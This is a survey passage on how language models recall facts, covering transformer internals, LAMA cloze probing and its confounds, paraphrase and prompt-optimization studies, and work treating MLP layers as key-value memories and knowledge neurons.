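# Factual recall in language models, from behavioural probing to causal localization

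## What it means for a language model to recall a fact

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Factual recall is its ability to complete a sentence about the world correctly using only what it learned in training, without a document or database. For example, given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model will typically continue with "Seattle". Training adjusted the network's millions or billions of parameters to make it better at predicting text, and this process encoded the association somewhere among them without a programmer writing it in. Research on factual recall investigates how the network represents the association, how it uses the association to produce a word, and what one would have to change to make it answer "Paris" instead.

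Factual recall is a topic in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Research on it also has practical uses, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, mention correcting a model's errors and keeping it up to date as the world changes.

### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The notation comes from knowledge bases, which are databases of facts such as Wikidata. In *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, Safavi and Koutra (2021) define a knowledge base as having a set of entities E and a set of relation types R, where every triple (s, r, o) takes its subject and object from E and its relation from R. In most large knowledge bases, people decide beforehand which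 types of entity and relation are allowed.

Users search a database of subject-relation-object triples with formal queries. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) gives the example of a query for Barack Obama's birthplace, which contains one code for Obama and another for the relation "place of birth". The database returns the object that completes the triple. To query a language model, someone has to put the subject and relation into words, as in "Barack Obama was born in", and leave the model to supply the object. One triple can be worded as many prompts. For example, "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle is in downtown" should both be completed with the same object.

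The triple is therefore a researcher's description of a fact, and the network need not contain anything with three slots. The description is also narrow, since it suits the location of a tower much better than the reasons a city built one. Hase and colleagues call the short English completions they study a basic form of factual knowledge, and they caution that trends may differ for other forms.

### Predicting the next token

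Before a model processes a sentence, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of some tens of thousands of entries. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters on which much of this research relies, receives the running example as nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. After the last of them the network produces a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

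p(v) = exp(z(v)) / (sum of exp(z(u)) over every token u in the vocabulary)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of "Seattle" exceeds that of "Portland" by 3, then "Seattle" is about twenty times as probable as "Portland", whatever the other logits are. An experimenter can record just the top-ranked token, or record the probability, which can reveal shifts too small to change the top-ranked token.

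A model predicts an answer of several tokens one token at a time. The probability of "New York" is the probability of "New" after the prompt, times the probability of "York" after the prompt plus "New". In general, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

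An autoregressive model, such as GPT, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked model, such as BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), learns to restore hidden tokens from the text on both sides. BERT's training hid a random 15 per cent of the tokens in each passage. Without this hiding, a network with several layers and access to both sides could pick up each word indirectly from its neighbours' vectors, and the prediction would be trivial. Devlin and colleagues compared the task to the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that dates from 1953, so a sentence with a blank that tests a model's knowledge of a fact is now called a cloze prompt. For a masked model the blank can stand anywhere, as in "The ___ is a tower in Seattle". An autoregressive model can use only the text before the blank, so researchers word its prompts to put the blank at the end.

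### The parts of a transformer

Both kinds of model are normally transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned entry in a table, and many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. A stack of layers then updates the token's vector, and its value after a given layer is called a hidden state. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the nine tokens of the running example yield 9 × 28 = 252 hidden states in a single run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, draw such a run as a grid of tokens by layers, and much later work refers to places in the network as cells in this grid.

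Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

In this formula, h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). A layer never replaces the vector, so it can undo an earlier layer's contribution only by adding something that cancels it. The literature calls this running sum the residual stream, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same equation, with slightly different symbols.

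Attention moves information from one token position to another, and no other part of the layer does so. For the token at position i, an attention head (one of several that work side by side in each layer) computes a weight for each position j and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights:

head output at i = sum over j of w(i, j) · V h(j)

Here h(j) is the state of token j after the previous layer and V is a learned matrix. To compute the weights, the head compares a "query" vector derived from token i with a "key" vector derived from token j. A softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. An autoregressive model sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and information flows only from left to right. BERT has no such restriction. The term a(l) is the sum of the outputs of all heads in the layer.

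The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately and uses the same weights at every position:

m(l) = W_out σ(W_in x)

The vector x is the token's current state, after attention has made its addition and a normalizing step has rescaled the result. (GPT-J is among the models that compute attention and MLP in parallel; there x lacks the same layer's attention output.) The input matrix W_in expands x into a longer list of numbers, the nonlinear function σ acts on each number by itself, and the output matrix W_out brings the list back to its original length. In the 2017 transformer W_in turned 512 numbers into 2,048, and σ replaced every negative number with zero. Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron, and multiplying out the formula gives

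m(l) = n(1) w(1) + n(2) w(2) + n(3) w(3) + …

where n(k) is the activation of neuron k and w(k) is the column of W_out that belongs to it. A neuron thus has a pattern of input that activates it, fixed by a row of W_in, and a vector that it adds to the sum when active. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

After the final layer, the network rescales the last token's state and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to produce the logits. The final state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP layer. If the rescaling is treated as fixed, the logit of "Seattle" is therefore also a sum, with one term from each of these components. Ferrando and colleagues use this decomposition to measure how much each component contributes directly to a prediction. Indirect contributions are harder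 to measure because each layer's input already contains what earlier layers added.

In the running example, the token "le" is the earliest position where an autoregressive model's state can depend on the whole name "Space Needle". Researchers call this position the last subject token. The architecture prevents the state at "le" from depending on later tokens, so the hidden states there are the same whether the relation that follows is "is in the city of" or "opened in the year". The model has to predict "Seattle" at "of", and information about the tower can reach that position only through attention. In BERT, by contrast, the state of every token can depend on the entire sentence.

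### Answering, carrying, changing

In a database, a fact is in the record that the program reads and returns, and overwriting that record changes the reply. For a transformer, asking where a fact is raises three separate questions, which later research often conflated: what the model returns, where it reads the information from, and where an edit would change the reply.

In one sense, a model recalls a fact if it gives the right answer. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* counts a model as knowing a fact if its top prediction for the blank is the true object. This is behavioural probing, which tests knowledge through a model's answers alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe behavioural study as the study of input-output pairs from a finite test set, with the model treated as a black box. The evidence is direct and easy to collect, but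 it depends on the prompt. A model that answers one wording incorrectly might answer another correctly. It may also give the right answer for the wrong reason, for instance if it tends to name Seattle after any sentence that mentions a needle.

Another question is which internal states carry the answer while the model runs. The network computes its hidden states afresh for each prompt, so the claim that the state at "le" after layer 12 carries the city is about one cell of the grid, either in one run or on average over many runs.

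Unlike the states, the weights are the same in every run. Making a model that answers "Seattle" answer "Paris" from now on, without adding anything to the prompt, requires changing some of them. Model editing aims to do this while leaving other answers as they were. The weights to change need not be the ones that produce the informative states. A vector that favours "Paris" could enter the running sum at many layers, and the architecture does not tie it to the layer that now contributes "Seattle". Hase and colleagues similarly distinguish where a model's representations carry factual information from where it is best to intervene to change what the model expresses. Words such as "stored" and "located" blur this distinction because they fit a temporary state about as well as a permanent weight.

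### Correlation and intervention

There are two kinds of evidence about a network's internals, and the weaker kind is correlational. It shows that some internal quantity varies with the property of interest. Researchers usually gather it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. For example, a researcher could collect the hidden state at the last subject token for a thousand landmarks and train a probe to name each landmark's city from that state alone. If the probe succeeds on landmarks it wasn't trained on, the states contain information about the city.

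A language model's hidden states may contain a fact that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train a probe after the model and on a separate task, so its accuracy describes the hidden states and not how the model makes its predictions. The probe may also have memorized its training examples. One check is to train the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the probe's. The difference, called selectivity, helps rule out memorization, but even high selectivity shows only that the information is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

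Evidence from intervention comes from changing something and observing what happens. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares this to a doctor looking for a change in a patient's health after the patient stops consuming nicotine. Neural networks suit this kind of study unusually well because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, an experimenter knows the causal structure down to the last parameter and can read every value at once, which is almost never possible elsewhere. However, the values have no evident meaning.

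The standard intervention on hidden states is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from a run on the same prompt about the Space Needle. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Seattle", that state affects the answer, which a probe could not show. Causal tracing, the best-known method in this field, is a variant that first corrupts the subject's embeddings. An effect at one state does not rule out effects at others, and Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and still miss the rest of what produces a behaviour. Patching also changes a state only in a single run, so it gives evidence about which states carry the answer. Finding out which weights would change the answer requires altering weights and testing the model again.

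Research on these questions began with models' outputs and later turned to their internals. From 2019 to 2021 it consisted largely of fill-in-the-blank tests. Between 2020 and 2022 interest shifted to MLP layers as possible memories, and in 2022 researchers introduced causal tracing and a method for rewriting single facts in the weights. In 2023 they compared the locations that tracing identifies with those where edits work, and described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer the question that asks for A given B. From then until 2026, researchers traced recall step by step through the layers and studied the side effects of edits, redundant storage, and facts that a model holds but does not state.

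## Testing what models know with fill-in-the-blank prompts, 2019 to 2021

Systematic testing of factual recall began with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook AI Research. Filling a database from text requires a chain of programs that find the names in a sentence, match them to entries and classify the relation between them, and errors accumulate along the chain. A language model can be queried without this chain, using any question that someone can put into words. Petroni and colleagues therefore asked how many facts were already present in models that had only learned to predict text. Without training the models further, they tested them on a collection of fill-in-the-blank (cloze) prompts called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis).

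"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (Petroni et al., 2019) counts a model as knowing the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can predict the missing object in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___".

### How LAMA works

LAMA takes its facts from four sources. Google-RE contains about 60,000 facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia, and LAMA uses those about places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. T-REx aligns Wikidata triples with Wikipedia text; LAMA includes 41 of its relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each. ConceptNet supplies common-sense relations, such as what birds can do. Petroni and colleagues also chose 305 questions from the question-answering dataset SQuAD that make sense without an accompanying passage, and reworded them by hand. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

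"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (2019) used one template for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, such as "[S] was born in [O]", replacing [S] with each subject's name and leaving [O] blank. For ConceptNet, it hid the object in an existing sentence. The model ranked candidate words for the blank.

They restricted the candidate answers in two ways. Each answer had to be a single token, because producing several tokens requires extra search settings that would obscure what the test was meant to measure. All models also ranked the same list of about 21,000 tokens shared by their vocabularies, because the right answer is harder to rank first in a longer list. ELMo, one of the older models in the comparison, has a vocabulary of some 800,000 tokens, while BERT has 30,000.

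The score, precision at k (P@k), is 1 for a fact if the correct object is among the model's top k candidates and 0 otherwise. Petroni and colleagues averaged it over the facts in each relation and then over relations. Some subjects had several valid objects (Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, for example), so they removed the other valid ones from the ranking before scoring the one under test.

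They compared the models with three baselines. The first ranks words by how often they are the object of the relation in the test data, which gives the best score possible for a model that always returns the same answer. The second is a relation extractor, a supervised network that builds a small database from the sentences known to express the test facts. Its more generous version has an "oracle" that credits it with the right answer whenever it extracts any triple with the right relation from the right sentence, even if the subject or object is wrong. The third, used for the SQuAD questions, is DrQA, a supervised system that retrieves Wikipedia articles and extracts an answer from them.

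BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored highest of the six language models on every source. The table gives mean P@1 in per cent.

| Source | Facts | Most frequent object | Supervised system | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 (extractor with oracle) | 10.5 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 (extractor with oracle) | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one relations | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 (extractor with oracle) | 34.2 |
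| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 (extractor with oracle) | 24.3 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 (extractor with oracle) | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 (DrQA) | 17.4 |

BERT-large did very well on the one-to-one relations, "capital" and "capital of", but barely beat the constant answer on many-to-many relations such as "shares border with". On the SQuAD questions, it had less than half of DrQA's score at P@1, but at P@10 it scored 57.1 per cent to DrQA's 63.5. Petroni and colleagues called this result remarkable, since BERT had no access to Wikipedia at test time and no training in answering questions. P@10 is lenient, though, since it gives full credit to a list with nine wrong answers. Exact matching is sometimes too strict. For example, BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", but LAMA accepts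 only "dog".

### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues noticed that the choice of template affected the results, and that for some relations they could find both better and worse wordings. They argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They pointed out that a conventional database has the same weakness, since a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the fact is stored under "works-for".

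A clumsy prompt can hide a fact that a model knows, so a wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance. (Research from 2024 onwards measured facts that models hold but do not state.) But a model's score on these prompts is a lower bound on its knowledge only if its right answers come from knowing the facts, because every lucky guess raises the score. Petroni and colleagues partly conceded that this condition might not hold, writing that BERT-large might not be right "for the right reasons" and could have picked up associations between words that often occur together. They also found that its precision on T-REx correlated with how often the object appears in its training text, but not with how often the subject does.

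### Guessing from the name and the template

BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, completes "The native language of Jean Marais is" with "French", which is correct. For Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, it answers "Italian". *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) used such cases to argue that BERT often guesses from the look of a name, a strategy that improves its score on LAMA because people with Italian-sounding names tend to speak Italian.

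To measure the effect, they deleted facts whose answers could be guessed from a name. A string filter removed every fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12 per cent of all facts and 81 per cent of those about manufacturers. For facts about people, they also gave BERT a prompt for each part of the person's name, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and deleted the fact if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions. On the remaining facts, which they called LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.6 to 23.0 per cent and BERT-base's from 29.2 to 20.2.

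Most of the drop came from the spelling of the names, and not from the deleted questions being easier in general. In one control, they replaced the tokens of each name with a single vector for the person or thing, computed from Wikipedia's text and links. Without the spelling, BERT-base scored 29.1 per cent on the original facts and 28.2 on the filtered ones. The filters probably also delete some facts that BERT had memorized, since a model can both know a person's language and associate the name with it.

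A model can also draw its answer from the template alone, regardless of the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA's T-REx portion but with every object equally common within its relation. The five most frequent objects of a relation cover 48 per cent of its facts on average in LAMA and 8 per cent in WIKI-UNI. A model that retrieves facts should therefore spread its answers more evenly on WIKI-UNI, but BERT-large's five most frequent predictions still covered 52 per cent of the prompts, compared with 58 per cent on LAMA. Its precision fell from 30.4 per cent on LAMA to 16.5 per cent on WIKI-UNI.

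Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well as the object, so that the prompt read "___ was born in ___", and recorded what BERT predicted for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of these predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution for full prompts. They concluded that BERT's predictions were "guided guessing", in which the template determines a distribution of likely answers and the subject shifts it moderately.

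Always guessing the most common answer in a WIKI-UNI relation would score only 1.7 per cent on average, about a tenth of BERT-large's remaining 16.5 per cent. The subject therefore does contribute to the model's predictions, although the dataset doesn't separate memorized facts from cues in the subject's name. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists another possible explanation, which Dufter and colleagues raised in 2021. The model may pick the word of the right type whose vector is most similar to the subject's, much as one could do with a fixed table of word vectors.

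### Negation, distraction and paraphrase

If a model's answer expresses a fact, adding "not" to the prompt should change it. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added a negation to each LAMA template and compared the predictions. BERT-large completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", at a slightly higher probability for the negated prompt. Its top prediction stayed the same for 45 per cent of the many-to-one prompts in T-REx and 54 per cent of the many-to-many ones. For the ELMo version trained on the most text, the figures were 89 and 81 per cent respectively.

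A lack of negated sentences in the training text might explain this, so Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, pairing 200 subjects with ten pairs of opposite adjectives. The model reproduced about 90 per cent of the sentences it had seen, but completed only about 20 per cent of the new ones correctly, although the patterns in the corpus determined the answers. After supervised training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every test sentence correctly. The architecture can thus represent negation, but fill-in-the-blank training had not taught it to. These results do not show that the model fails to store facts, because a network could hold the association between birds and flying in its weights and have no mechanism that reacts to "not".

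Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", for example, the model changed its answer to "talk". They called this mispriming, after priming experiments in psychology. On many-to-one relations in T-REx, a random word lowered BERT-large's precision by 22 points, a word that was the right answer for another subject lowered it by 48, and a word that BERT had ranked among its top candidates lowered it by 60. On birthplaces from Google-RE, the last kind of misprime eliminated nearly every correct answer. Even with twenty neutral sentences between the misprime and the question, precision on many-to-one relations fell by 41 points. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the mechanism is closer to "relatively shallow pattern matching" than to recall of learned facts.

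The layout of the input affects how easily BERT is distracted. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) paired each LAMA question with a passage about the wrong subject that contained a plausible wrong answer. BERT-large's score fell by 12.4 points when the passage and question were run together, but by only 0.5 when they were marked as separate segments, which BERT's input format allows. Petroni and colleagues suspect that BERT can discount an unrelated passage because its training included judging whether one segment follows another. Distraction by a stray word may therefore reflect how BERT processes a single run of text more than how firmly it has learned a fact.

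Paraphrase is a fairer test because it keeps the meaning the same. For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) compiled ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. They started with LAMA's templates and added correct paraphrases from an existing automatic collection, wordings found by searching Wikipedia and others they wrote themselves. Graduate students agreed with 95.5 per cent of the paraphrases in a sample. For relations with one right answer per subject, the researchers compared every pair of wordings and counted how often the model gave the same object for both. They made the task easier by letting the model choose only among objects that occur in the relation.

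BERT-large gave the same answer to both prompts in 61.1 per cent of the pairs. For Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, it filled the blank with "Amsterdam" after "was born in", "Madagascar" after "is native to" and "Luxembourg" in a template ending in "-born person". Consistency varied by relation, from 92 per cent for "capital of" to 44 per cent for "owned by".

The same data give three estimates of BERT-large's factual knowledge. The model named the right object for 48.1 per cent of the facts with LAMA's own template, for 65.7 per cent with at least one of the paraphrases, and for 29.5 per cent with all of them. On the lower-bound argument, the largest figure is closest to the truth, because a single success is enough to reveal a fact. But a relation has almost nine templates on average, and with a short list of candidates some of the extra successes will be luck. Requiring success on every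 template underestimates the model's knowledge, because one awkward template can exclude a fact that the model does hold.

Elazar and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by continuing BERT-base's training with a penalty for giving different probabilities to paraphrases. Training on only three relations raised consistency on 25 others from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports considerably lower consistency in other languages than in English. Models newer than BERT's generation are also sensitive to wording. According to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options of multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by 12 to 13 per cent, and frontier models showed the same behaviour.

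### The search for better prompts

If hand-written templates understate a model's knowledge, better prompts should reveal more of it. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* built new templates from the words that connect the subject and object of a known fact in Wikipedia sentences, and paraphrased existing templates by translating them into German and back. Using the prompt that worked best on a separate set of Wikidata facts raised BERT-base's accuracy on T-REx from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent. Combining the predictions of several prompts with learned weights raised it to 39.6 per cent.

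AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, uses prompts that don't have to be sentences. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, describe each prompt as the subject, a fixed number of "trigger" tokens and the blank. An algorithm uses the model's gradients to replace the trigger tokens, one at a time, with tokens that make the right answers on the training facts more probable. The prompt it produced for citizenship includes "badminton pieces internationally representing". With AutoPrompt's prompts, BERT-base reached 42.2 per cent.

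Zhong and colleagues went a step further with OptiPrompt. Since a transformer works on vectors, a prompt need not consist of tokens at all. OptiPrompt places vectors v(1) to v(m), typically five or ten of them, in the prompt and adjusts their values by gradient descent. For each relation it minimizes

loss = −(1/N) · sum over training pairs (s, o) of log P(o | s, v(1), …, v(m))

where N is the number of training pairs and P is the probability that BERT gives to the object o for the blank. BERT's own weights stay fixed. When they started from the vectors of the words in the hand-written templates, they reached 48.6 per cent.

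Zhong and colleagues then asked whether BERT-base really held that many more facts than anyone had thought. The facts have regularities that a model can learn from the training set, even though no test fact appears in it. In the "continent" relation, for example, 72 per cent of the answers are "Antarctica". A simple word-counting classifier trained on the Wikidata facts, with no language model, answered 24.6 per cent of LAMA correctly, including 62 per cent of the manufacturer questions.

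A control experiment ran OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's architecture and random weights. This network had never seen any text, so any correct answers must have come from the prompt's training. OptiPrompt scored 19.9 per cent on it, against 50.8 per cent on the real BERT-base with the same test facts. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but its prompts still exploited the training data on the real BERT. For "position held", it found a string of words that made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject. Small changes to a natural sentence can have a similar effect. BERT predicted "bishop" more than five times as often with "has the position of a" as with "has the position of".

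Zhong and colleagues next split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if either the word-counting classifier or a BERT trained on the same data from randomized weights or embeddings could predict it. BERT-base's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Facts | Hand-written | Hand-written and paraphrased, best single prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
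| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

On the hard facts, AutoPrompt loses most of its gain over the hand-written templates, keeping only 2.4 points. OptiPrompt keeps a gain of 8.7 points, which suggests that it elicits some facts that plain sentences miss. Zhong and colleagues warn that the hard facts may still contain patterns that their classifiers failed to find.

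In a related result, Cao and colleagues found that a template scored better when the answers it elicited without a subject were distributed more like the right answers in LAMA. For the relation "work location", for example, BERT-large scored 11 per cent with "x used to work in y" and 40 per cent with "x was born in y".

Like the linear probes of the previous section, a prompt trained on facts can memorize its training examples, so it needs the same kind of control. Its score is no longer a lower bound on what the model learned from text, because part of it comes from the prompt's training data. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of the field, still treated it as unclear whether optimized prompts reveal knowledge the model already has or supply it themselves.

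### Closed-book questions and model size

Other researchers used ordinary questions instead of templates. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned T5, a transformer that produces an output text from an input text, on pairs of questions and answers. They then tested it on questions alone, with no article to read and no search engine, and called this closed-book question answering. Unlike in LAMA, answers could be several tokens long.

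Roberts and colleagues also tested whether models with more parameters store more facts. Their largest model, with around 11 billion, was more than ten times the size of any that earlier studies had tested, and performance improved with size. *Knowledge Prompts* (2022) lists scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, of 17.4, 22.7 and 28.3 for the small, base and large versions of T5, and 51.0 for the 11-billion-parameter model of Roberts and colleagues. The last score is not due to size alone, because that model also had extra training on Wikipedia text with an emphasis on names of entities.

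*Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) overstates what such a test shows when it says that a model can do well only if it can store the facts in its parameters. Training on question-answer pairs teaches the format of an answer, but it can also teach which answers are common, as prompt training does. Failures are also ambiguous. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, another text-to-text transformer, had trouble both remembering details and using what it had remembered to answer a question.

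### Several routes to the same answer

When BERT completes the sentence about Jean Marais with "French", it may have stored a fact about the actor, it may have associated "Jean" with French, or the template may favour French, which is the answer for 60 per cent of the native-language facts in the training data that Zhong and colleagues used. More than one of these may contribute to the same prediction. Filters and random controls estimate how much of a total score could come from guessing, but they can't show which strategy a model used for a particular prediction. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that their own analysis couldn't either.

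An early look at BERT's hidden states did not resolve this either. Elazar and colleagues took the final-layer states at the blank for many subjects and paraphrases and grouped them by similarity. The groups mostly followed the template's wording rather than the subject, and the strength of this effect barely correlated with how consistently BERT answered. Evidently only a small part of the state determines the answer, and this method could not isolate it. Zhong and colleagues hoped that later work would explain how a network's parameters organize information about an entity and how a prompt retrieves it.

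## MLP layers as memories and the search for knowledge neurons, 2020 to 2022

Fill-in-the-blank tests could not show how a network's parameters store knowledge about an entity. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) observed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that most analysis had focused on attention, even though the MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters. They proposed that the MLP layers work as a memory.

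### Keys and the text that activates them

Geva and colleagues call a neuron's row of W_in its key and its column of W_out its value. The more closely the hidden state matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds. Key-value memory networks, an older design, work almost the same way but use a softmax to make the activations sum to one. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues noticed the resemblance in 2017. Attention also has keys, but it computes them from the tokens of each text, whereas a neuron's key is a fixed part of the model.

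The formula holds for every MLP layer, even an untrained one, so calling the parameters keys and values is not evidence that the layer works as a memory. Geva and colleagues therefore looked for the inputs that activate each key. They used a 16-layer autoregressive model trained on WikiText-103, which contains more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, each with its own key, and they sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in all. They computed each sampled key's activation on every sentence prefix in the training text ("I", "I love" and "I love dogs" for the sentence "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation. Graduate students in language processing then searched each set of 25 for patterns that occurred in at least three prefixes, and labelled each pattern "shallow", such as a repeated word, or "semantic", such as a shared topic.

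The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the prefixes. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10. Geva and colleagues also found support for this difference between layers without using annotators. When they deleted the last token of a prefix, the activation changed less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

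The annotators saw only the top 25 of more than 100 million prefixes for each key, so their labels describe only its strongest responses. A single annotator judged each key, and the study did not compare the keys with random directions.

### Values and the words they promote

To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues treated it as the network's final state, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and applying a softmax to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If a neuron works as a memory of what follows a pattern, the most probable word for its value should be the word that came next in the text that most strongly activates its key.

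In layers 1 to 10, a value's top word almost never matched the word that followed its key's strongest prefix. From layer 11 the two matched for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, a small minority but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected from a random choice among about 270,000 words. The match was better for the 100 values with the most confident top word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, that word followed at least one of the key's 50 strongest prefixes. The top word of one value in layer 15 was "part", which followed 92 per cent of its key's strongest prefixes, as in "in large part". Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may represent words differently, in which case the unembedding matrix is unsuitable for reading their values.

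A layer's output usually combines many memories rather than returning the content of one. Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value. When it matched a value's top word, the word was often a common one such as "the", or the input was very short.

A follow-up with two autoregressive models, the one from the first study and GPT-2, examined how values change a prediction. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed that a neuron with activation n and value v changes the probability of each word u according to

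p(u) after ∝ p(u) before × exp(n · e(u) · v)

where e(u) is the row of the unembedding matrix for u. (The formula ignores the normalizing step that some models apply.) A positive product e(u) · v, with positive n, makes the word more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Annotators looked for patterns among the 30 words that each sampled value promoted most. One GPT-2 value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Unlike the earlier study, this one included a control, which used random vectors with the same mean and spread as the values. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 per cent of the values' top words belonged to a recognizable concept, against 22.7 per cent for the random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. The concepts appeared at all depths, unlike the agreement with next words.

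In 2020 Geva and colleagues conjectured that an MLP layer might veto the current leading word. Measurements in 2022 suggested that the layer instead pushes other words past it. When a word lost first place, the layer's ten strongest neurons had on average given it a score near zero. Geva and colleagues also held ten GPT-2 neurons with values for harmless concepts at high activation. This confirmed that values affect the output, as the share of toxic completions on a set of difficult prompts fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, with some loss of fluency.

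None of these experiments tested facts. A value that favours words for drinks could help with many sentences, but it contains no subject or relation.

### Scoring a neuron's contribution to a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that a few MLP neurons express each fact, and called these knowledge neurons. They studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, using ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues' collection of paraphrased templates. They kept the 34 relations with at least four templates, which gave them 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts. For each prompt, they examined only the neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer.

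Their method scores every neuron by its contribution to the right answer. The simplest such score is the gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes as the neuron's activation changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) had shown why this can fail. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although f would be 0 if x were 0. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along the path from a baseline to the actual input.

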